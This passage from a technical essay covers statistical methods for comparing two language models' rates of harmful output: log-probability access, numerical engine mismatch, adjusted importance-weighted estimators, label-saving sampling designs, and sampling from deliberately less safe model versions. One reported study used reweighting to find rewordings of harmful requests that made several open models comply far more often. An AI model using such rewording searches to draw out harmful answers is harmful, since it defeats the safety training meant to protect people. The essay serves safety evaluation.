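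Google's forum has similar reports. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user requests log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and gets an error message that the model does not support them. These posts all concern earlier model generations, and access has varied between versions, so an outsider has to check the documentation for the exact model.

If an API returns log probabilities and lets the user write the start of the model's answer, an outsider can score a response one token at a time. For each token, the outsider sends the prompt and the response so far, then reads the probability of the next token. A 500-token response to a 200-token prompt takes 500 requests and about 225,000 input tokens. At $8 per million tokens, this costs $1.80, compared with about half a cent for scoring the whole response in a single pass. The method fails when the next token is not on the API's list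 of most likely tokens. *openai responses options*, a file in a developer kit, gives OpenAI's limit as 20 tokens per position. For any other token, the outsider knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth.

### Numerical differences between engines

Even with access to the model's weights, the developer gets slightly different probabilities from different software. Companies usually generate responses with an inference engine built for speed but train models with separate code. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains why the results differ. Computers round after each operation, so a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added, and the two programs use different orders. Inference engines also often store intermediate results at lower precision.

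The order can change even within one engine, because it depends on how many responses the engine processes together. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top token varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across batch sizes or types of GPU. These tests used BF16, a common 16-bit number format.

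Numerical precision strongly affects how much log probabilities differ between engines. In *Relax* (2026), the log probabilities from a training engine and an inference engine for Qwen3-4B differed by an average of 0.0122 nats per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* found that the gap over whole responses grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

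How much these errors matter depends on whether they cancel. If they are independent and roughly normal, with an average size of 0.0122 nats, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.34 nats. If they all had the same sign, the sum would be 6.1 nats.

Li and colleagues found a systematic error. Their inference engine stored the model in FP8, an 8-bit format, and its log-probabilities differed from the training code's by about 0.02 nats per token. Over long responses, the gap grew to 8.9 nats. The per-token differences do not cancel because the engine samples tokens from its own distribution, and on average it gives them a higher probability than the training code does. A developer who uses the training code would therefore underestimate the probability of such a response by a factor of about 7,300. With a BF16 engine, the gap was below 0.001 nats per token.

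Averages can also hide large errors on a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the gap for Qwen3-1.7B was small on average but reached nearly 1 nat for some tokens. Larger errors are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that two engines gave the same tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model after training, the ratio of the probabilities averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens accounted for nearly all of the variance.

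The best remedy is to compute all the probabilities with one engine, at the precision used to generate the responses. Developers can easily make the mistake of using recorded log probabilities for the model that wrote a response and computing the other model's with the training code. In the FP8 example, this would make every response look thousands of times too probable under the model that wrote it. Nearly all scores would move to +1 or −1, and the saving would disappear.

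To check the scoring, the developer can rescore some responses under the model that wrote them and compare the totals with those recorded during generation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removed every difference between two engines for Qwen3-8B by making both do the calculations in the same order, so exact agreement is possible. Such engines tend to be slower, but a harm comparison needs them only for generating the responses and scoring the harmful ones.

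### How wrong probabilities bias the estimate

Sakhi and colleagues calculate the bias when the importance weights are slightly wrong. Suppose every weight is too high by a small fraction δ. For the pooled weighted estimator, their formula becomes

bias ≈ δ × the sum over harmful responses of 2AB / (A + B)

averaged over prompts. The sum measures how much the two models overlap on harmful responses, and it also determines how many labels pooling saves. The estimator is therefore most sensitive to errors in exactly the cases where it is most useful. The paired difference has no such bias because it does not use the weights.

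Suppose the baseline's true harmful-output rate is 1% and the candidate's is 0.5%, because the candidate gives every harmful response half as often. If every weight is 10% too high, the estimated difference is −0.43 percentage points instead of −0.50. If every weight is 65% too high, as in the earlier example of a tiny error at each of 500 tokens, the estimate is only −0.14 points. The same error would make two identical models with a rate of 1% appear to differ by half a percentage point.

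Random errors also bias the estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, the identical copy's effective sample size of 26% in *Causal Judge Evaluation* would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response. Errors of that size would shrink the estimated difference in the example from its true value of −0.50 points to about −0.40, because they move scores towards zero more than away from it.

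Sakhi and colleagues propose an adjusted estimator that relies less on the weights the less the developer trusts them. With equal numbers of responses, a harmful response counts

[(1 − γ)w − 1] / [(1 + γ)w + 1] if the baseline wrote it

[(1 + γ)w − 1] / [(1 + γ)w + 1] if the candidate wrote it

where γ measures the distrust. In the table, the first number in each cell applies to a baseline response and the second to a candidate response.

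| γ | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled weighted estimator) | −0.33 / −0.33 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | −0.50 / 0 | −0.33 / +0.33 |
| 10 | −0.85 / +0.69 | −0.83 / +0.83 |
| no limit (paired difference) | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 |

If the weights are correct, the estimate is unbiased for every γ, so trusting them too little loses only part of the saving.

The value of γ can differ between responses. Sakhi and colleagues prefer to make it grow with the size of the log ratio, up to a cap, so that responses on which the models agree still count as zero. They argue that this suits probabilities learned from data. For language models, a constant γ or one that grows with the response's length seems safer, because numerical errors can be just as large when two models agree.

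Their derivation suggests setting γ to n times the squared relative error in the weight. With 4,700 responses from each model and a 10% error, this gives γ = 47, which is nearly the paired difference. That is too cautious when harm is rare, because the derivation replaces the square of the average error with the average squared error. When the baseline's rate is 1%, this overstates the squared bias about 100-fold. If every harmful response has the same weight and the same error, the best value of γ is about 0.47.

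Sakhi and colleagues tested the adjusted estimators in a simulation with 10 actions and equal groups. They introduced error into the probabilities by mixing each system's true probabilities with a gradually increasing share of a uniform distribution. When one system concentrated on fewer actions than the other, the unadjusted estimators quickly became less accurate and were sometimes worse than the ordinary difference. The adjusted estimators had less error than the ordinary difference in every scenario, even when the error in the probabilities was large. However, Sakhi and colleagues could increase the distrust along with the error in the probabilities because they had created that error themselves. A developer has to estimate it, for example by scoring the same responses with two engines.

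### Comparing models without probabilities

*OTROPE* avoids using response probabilities by reweighting the older model's labelled responses so that the distribution of their embeddings resembles that of the new model's unlabelled responses. It chooses the weights by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. In the simplest version, each unlabelled response adds an equal amount of weight to the labelled response closest to it. These weights replace the probability ratios in an ordinary doubly robust estimate.

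The proof that the estimate converges to the true value assumes that the old model's responses cover every region of embedding space that the new model's responses occupy, and that the judge's error changes smoothly across that space. To show how fast the estimate converges, *OTROPE* also assumes that labelled responses are not too sparse in any of those regions. The guaranteed rate is slow if responses vary in many ways. With five effective dimensions, halving the part of the error that depends on labels could take 32 times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

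In simulations with 2,000 unlabelled responses, *OTROPE* had lower error than IPS, ordinary doubly robust estimation and prediction-powered inference at every level of difference between the models. However, the embedding in these simulations contained the exact direction in which the responses differed and on which the outcome depended, which real embeddings do not.

The real tests estimated how often people preferred a model's responses to its opponents'. The table gives the average error in this win rate over 10 repetitions with a weighted panel of small judges. The doubly robust estimator used weights from a classifier because the real probabilities were unavailable.

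| Model evaluated | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | One large judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, mixed | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.228 |

The results varied considerably between repetitions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard deviation of *OTROPE*'s error was 0.077, almost as large as the error itself. With a simple word-count embedding, *OTROPE* had or tied for the lowest error in three of four settings on Chatbot Arena.

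These errors are far too large for comparing rare harms. The smallest in the table, 0.010, is one percentage point, twice the difference between harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%. *OTROPE* was not tested on harm labels. Its error might be smaller when nearly all labels are zero, but the smoothness assumption is doubtful for harm. An outsider who can sample from both models but cannot get response probabilities would do better to label some of each model's responses and use the paired difference, with a cheap judge to reduce the number of labels needed.

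## Choosing which responses to sample and label

In most of the comparisons so far, the developer drew equal numbers of responses from the two models and labelled all of them or a random subset. A developer who controls the test can also choose how many responses to draw from each model, which ones to label, and whether to draw some from a third model.

### Dividing the responses between the models

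Let t be the share of responses that come from the candidate. Jeunen shows that t affects the weighted estimator's variance through

J(t) = the sum over responses of (A − B)² / [t × A + (1 − t) × B] × (h − c)²

averaged over prompts, where c is the constant subtracted from each label. This function has a single minimum, which need not be at one half. In Jeunen's simulation, one system put 95% of its probability on a single safe action, and the other spread half of its probability evenly over 100 actions. Over five million trials, the variance was lowest when about 81% of the samples came from the more varied system, and it was 18% lower than with an even split. The cautious system rarely takes the actions on which the two systems differ, so most of its samples add little.

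For harm comparisons, c is close to zero and only harmful responses count. If the two models share no harmful responses, the best share of labels to give the candidate is √p_A / (√p_A + √p_B). If the candidate's rate is 0.5% and the other model's is 1%, that share is 41%, which saves only 3% of the labels compared with an even split.

The split matters more when the models overlap. If the candidate gives every harmful response half as often as the baseline does, sampling only from the baseline is best, and takes about 780 labels instead of 1,040. But the developer would then miss any new kinds of harm from the candidate. If the candidate also gives a new harmful response once in 2,000 tries, the best share is 48%.

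An even split is therefore a sensible default. It also needs at most twice as many labels as the best split, because t × A + (1 − t) × B cannot exceed A + B, which is twice the sampling probability under an even split.

Jeunen suggests starting with an even split between the models and adjusting it once the first labels show which model's labels vary more. The estimate stays unbiased if each response's weight uses the split that applied when the developer sampled it. He argues that this differs from peeking at the result because the adjustment depends on the variance, not the estimated difference. When harm is rare, this distinction matters little, since the variance of a model's labels is almost equal to its harmful-output rate. A saving of a few percent hardly justifies the added complexity.

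### The best sampling distribution

Changing the split raises or lowers the probability of all the candidate's responses together. Gupta and Maji ask how often one should sample each individual response. Suppose the developer samples response y with probability C(y|x) and uses Δ-IPS with a predicted label, so that only the prediction's error has to be weighted. Let u be the root mean square of that error for the response. C then affects the variance only through

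V = the sum over responses of (A − B)² × u² / C

To find the best C, write d for |A − B| × u. Each d is the product of √C and d/√C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares, so

(sum of d)² ≤ (sum of C) × (sum of d²/C) = V

because C sums to 1. V therefore cannot be smaller than (sum of d)², and it equals that minimum when C is proportional to d:

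C(y|x) = |A(y|x) − B(y|x)| × u / (the sum of the same product over all responses)

The developer should sample a response often if the models give it very different probabilities and its label is hard to predict. If a predictor accurately estimates that a response has probability r of being harmful, then u is √(r(1 − r)). Without a prediction to subtract, u is √r.

In the prompt with three possible responses, both models give the first harmful response equally often, so the rule never samples it. A developer who already knew every label would sample only the second harmful response. Every term would then be −0.01, and one label would give the right answer. But a developer who knew every label wouldn't need to collect any, so the number of labels saved in practice depends on how well the developer can predict harm beforehand.

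Research on choosing test cases this way is older than language models. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* derives the distribution of test inputs that gives the most statistical power for comparing a baseline model with a challenger on a fixed labelling budget.

In Gupta and Maji's simulations, described earlier, the best design needed 39% to 51% as much traffic as a balanced test to reach the same accuracy, even though the balanced test already used the pooled weights. The design's mean squared error was 12% to 19% of that of the ordinary difference in means. Its error was also 59% to 74% of that of the best split between the two systems, so choosing individual actions helped. With 10,000 observations, the design picked the worse system in 5% to 13% of tests, compared with 15% to 23% for the balanced test.

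The 39% to 51% figures count only new observations. They exclude the 10,000 or 30,000 earlier observations with known outcomes that Gupta and Maji used to fit the design. A developer with labels from previous models may already have such data, but one who has to collect it could end up saving no labels overall.

### Why a language model cannot sample this way

With 75 actions, a computer can calculate |A − B| × u for each action and divide by the total. However, a language model writes one token at a time. To choose the first token in the right proportion, the developer would need to add up |A − B| × u over every response that begins with that token, and there are far too many. The value of u also depends on the finished text, since a response that starts with a warning may end in a refusal or in instructions.

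Gupta and Maji protect against bad predictions by choosing an action uniformly at random 5% of the time. The equivalent here would be to sample random strings of tokens, which are nearly all gibberish.

Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model at each token. If a token has probability 1% before an update and 2% after it, then at an amplification of 1 its probability is about 4% before rescaling. Sampling this way produces more of the behaviour that the update made more common, and swapping the two versions would produce more of the behaviour that it made less common.

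The developer can calculate the probability of each amplified response and so could reweight it. But the exaggerated differences multiply over hundreds of tokens, so the weights would vary enormously. Amplification therefore looks more useful for discovering new kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are.

### Generating many responses and labelling a few

Generating a response costs about two cents and labelling one takes an expert minutes, so the developer can approximate the best distribution by being selective about labels:

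1. Draw a large pool with N responses from each model.
2. Run a cheap judge on every response, and if possible compute the score s, which is (A − B) / (A + B).
3. Choose a labelling probability π for each response, roughly in proportion to |s| × u.
4. Label each response with probability π, and divide its contribution by π.

The estimate is (1/N) × the sum of s × h / π over the labelled responses, where π is a response's chance of being labelled. A response with a one in twenty chance counts 20 times because it represents itself and 19 similar responses that the developer didn't label. Responses appear in the pool in proportion to A + B, and the developer keeps them in proportion to |A − B| / (A + B) × u, so the labelled responses follow Gupta and Maji's rule.

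The table shows the totals required for 80% power when the two models' harmful-output rates are 1% and 0.5%. The judge is the one from the previous sections, which flags 80% of harmful responses and 0.5% of harmless ones. The developer labels every flagged response and a random share of the rest, without using response probabilities, so s is +1 or −1.

| Share of unflagged responses labelled | Responses generated | Labels | Labelled harmful responses that the judge missed |
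|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,400 | 9,400 | 14 |
| 1 in 5 | 17,000 | 3,500 | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | 45,000 | 2,700 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 196,000 | 4,100 | 3 |

Labelling one in 20 unflagged responses requires 2,700 labels, compared with about 5,200 for prediction-powered inference with the same judge and randomly chosen labels. Labelling only one in 100 is counterproductive, because each harmful response the judge missed then counts 100 times, and the added noise outweighs the saving in labels. Generating the 45,000 responses costs about $1,000.

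When we label one in 20, over 80% of the variance comes from about three missed responses (last column), so the usual confidence interval is unreliable. Labelling one in five is probably better. It requires 800 more labels, but no single response then counts more than five times.

If the judge misses 40% of harmful responses instead of the 20% the developer expected, the one-in-20 design needs about 80% more labels for the same power. The estimate remains unbiased because unflagged responses still have a known chance of being labelled. If the developer had labelled only flagged responses, the comparison would have left out the harmful ones the judge missed.

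Liu and colleagues found the same danger in tests on human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. Labelling some groups of responses more heavily than others reduced the error in some datasets but increased it where the judge gave confident scores and human verdicts varied. Using a first batch of human labels to decide where to label next, rather than relying on the judge's scores alone, lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference tests. The ordinary 95% intervals from this procedure contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with labels in proportion to the size of each group. For rare harm, the arithmetic above favours unequal labelling more strongly than it would for preferences, because nearly all unflagged responses have the same label.

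Response probabilities can further reduce the number of labels needed when overlap varies between responses. Suppose half of all responses, harmful or not, are equally likely under both models and each of the rest comes from only one of them. Pooling halves the required sample because half of the harmful responses score zero. The developer can also identify the responses that will score zero before labelling and skip them, which reduces the number of labels to a quarter. If |s| is about the same for every response, as it is for most long responses from different models, the developer can't use the scores to choose which ones to label. This method also requires computing probabilities for the whole pool, not just the harmful responses.

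Choosing prompts can reduce labeling as much as choosing responses can, and it requires no probabilities. In the scattered set from the first section, only 10% of prompts can produce harm. If a developer knew which prompts these were and tested only those, they would need about 430 responses from each model instead of 4,390. Old labels of the baseline's responses can roughly identify these prompts. The candidate may fail on different ones, so some of the remaining prompts' responses also need to be labeled and weighted accordingly. Another 430 candidate responses to the remaining prompts would have a 99% chance of including a harmful one if the candidate's harmful-output rate on those prompts were 1%.

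### Sampling from a less safe model

If one in 10,000 responses is harmful, even a large pool contains few harmful ones. The developer can instead sample from a model that responds harmfully more often and reweight the results.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of this problem, estimating how often a random input would make one particular token the model's most probable output. Choosing inputs that made that output likely and then reweighting them worked better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating into its tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the second approach by estimating how much probability lies in a rare-event region of the model's activations.

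Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt and measured how often random sampling leads to a harmful answer. For each of five models, they made a family of less safe versions, altered to different degrees. To choose among these, they drew a pilot sample from the whole family on 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They picked the version that gave the highest probability to the kinds of harmful response the original model would give, and used it for every request.

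They then drew 1,000 responses to each request from the less safe version, reweighted them, and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary responses from the original model. Most of the estimates agreed closely, in line with the 10- to 20-fold saving mentioned earlier. When the harmful-output rate was 1 in 10,000, 500 reweighted responses were enough, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

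A more strongly altered version of the model produces more harmful responses, but they resemble the original's less, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues compared 500-sample estimates from versions altered to different degrees with the 10,000-sample references. For all five models, the version they selected with their method gave the lowest error.

They repeated the comparison for flattery and made-up facts, testing two of the models with 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

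The reference values are imprecise when harm is rare. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 the reference sample contains one harmful response on average. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the reference sample contained no harm. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could therefore enter the comparison only if its reference value was at least ten times too high.

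A separate check, more convincing for low rates, used the reweighted estimates to find the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of each request, then drew 100 ordinary responses from the original model. These responses confirmed that the chosen wordings were dangerous. On a subset of 100 requests, the share that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the chosen one for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

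*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tested the method independently and got less favourable results, using Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and averaging over five runs. The paper's own method samples only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished responses that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to account for this.

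| Type of request | Reference rate | Estimate from less safe model | Harmful share of less safe model's responses | Weighted ensemble estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 0.31% |

The less safe model probably did badly because it responded harmfully no more often than the original on the first two types and only slightly more often on the third (fourth column). It could therefore hardly have improved on ordinary sampling, and the test is weak evidence of how a well-chosen less safe model would perform. The test does show that a developer should check how often the less safe model responds harmfully before relying on it.

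### One labelled sample for both models

Angell and colleagues estimate one model's rate at a time. For a comparison, the developer can use the less safe model as the third model in Δ-IPS. The same labels then apply to both the candidate and the baseline, and each harmful response contributes (A − B) / C.

Suppose the less safe model responds harmfully 20% of the time, and the candidate gives each harmful response half as often as the baseline. If the less safe model gives the different harmful responses in the same proportions as the baseline, each one contributes the same amount, and 80% power takes about 31 labeled responses, of which about six would be harmful. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how rarely the baseline and candidate respond harmfully. It is the same for rates of 1% and 0.5%, which ordinarily take 9,400 labels, as for 0.01% and 0.005%, which ordinarily take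 940,000.

In practice, a less safe model will favour some harmful responses over others. If the log ratios are normally distributed and the baseline's harmful responses diverge from the less safe model's by D nats, the number of labels is 7.85 × (e^(2D) / 0.2 − 1).

| Divergence D on harmful responses (nats) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| 1 | 280 |
| 2 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 16,000 |

At 3 nats the method is worse than an ordinary test for rates of 1% and 0.5% but about 60 times better for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%. The bottom row is optimistic because a typical sample would miss the largest weights. Using a less safe model's responses instead of ordinary ones thus makes the method's performance depend on how closely the two models' harmful responses match rather than on how rare harm is.

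Angell and colleagues have the less safe model write only the first part of a response and the original model finish it. This keeps the sampling distribution close to the original model's, because the later tokens have the same probability under both and drop out of the weight. When two models are being compared, this works only for the one that finishes the response. If the baseline finishes it, the later tokens still affect the candidate's weight.

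### What the less safe model misses

A less safe version of the baseline tends to produce the same kinds of harm as the baseline. Sampling from either one can therefore miss new kinds of harm from the candidate and make the candidate look too safe. A less safe version of the candidate may omit harmful responses that the update removed, which would lead the developer to underestimate the improvement.

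The sample can also become outdated when the definition of harm changes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* tested this on toxic stories from a small model. It tuned the less safe model to a strict definition of toxicity, and the estimate under that definition was 3% off. When it reused the same samples with a looser definition, the estimate was 0.012%, less than half the true rate of 0.029%. The weighted ensemble's estimates stayed within about 14% of the true rates because its samples came from the original model and so included mildly toxic stories.

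Mixing in ordinary responses limits the damage. Suppose a quarter of the responses come from the candidate, a quarter from the baseline, and half from less safe versions of the two. C is then the average of the four models' probabilities, weighted by those proportions. No response can have a weight larger than 4 in either direction, and the sample can include any response that either model can produce. C is always at least half of what it would be in an even split between candidate and baseline, so the test needs at most about twice as many labels as the pooled weighted estimator. In the ideal case above, mixing in ordinary responses raises the number of labels needed from 31 to about 68.

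The developer should choose one of the four models for each response and sample the whole response from it. Angell and colleagues instead mix the models' probabilities at every token. This ensures that any response the original model could produce can be sampled, but it puts a much looser limit on the weights. If each token's probability is the average of the original model's and the less safe model's, a 100-token response could have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

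With 68 labels, only about 17 responses come from the candidate, far too few to reveal a new kind of harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing a new kind that makes up 0.5% of the candidate's responses, the developer needs about 600 of them, or 2,400 labels in total. If the new kind makes up only 0.005%, the developer needs 60,000 of the candidate's responses and a cheap judge to screen them. A less safe model can therefore greatly reduce the work of comparing familiar kinds of harm, but finding unfamiliar ones takes almost as much work as before.

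### Extrapolating from interpolated models

Another 2026 method uses no weights. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of it by averaging their scores for each next token. A blend parameter α runs from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extrapolate to α = 1.

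The extrapolation assumes that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls linearly as α rises. For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the extrapolated rate at α = 1 is about 0.03%. Pernice and Aranguri observed this pattern in their data but have no proof of it, and they warn that it may fail elsewhere. If the true curve bends down near α = 1, more samples from the blends will not reveal it.

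They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 tries and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. This test measured only how well each method ranked requests by risk, so estimates that were ten times too high for every request would have scored just as well.

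Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test. However, the importance sampling drew from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The result therefore does not show that extrapolation would beat importance sampling from a well-chosen less safe model.

When comparing two models, the method helps because long responses do not produce extreme weights. But a slight bend in either model's line could produce an error as large as the effect of a safety update, which might halve the harmful-output rate. The errors would cancel in the ratio of the two rates only if both lines bent in the same way.

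The ranking is still useful for choosing prompts. A developer could extrapolate for both models, label more responses to the prompts that look risky for either one, and weight the results to account for how often each prompt was chosen. A wrong extrapolation would then waste some labels but would not bias the comparison.
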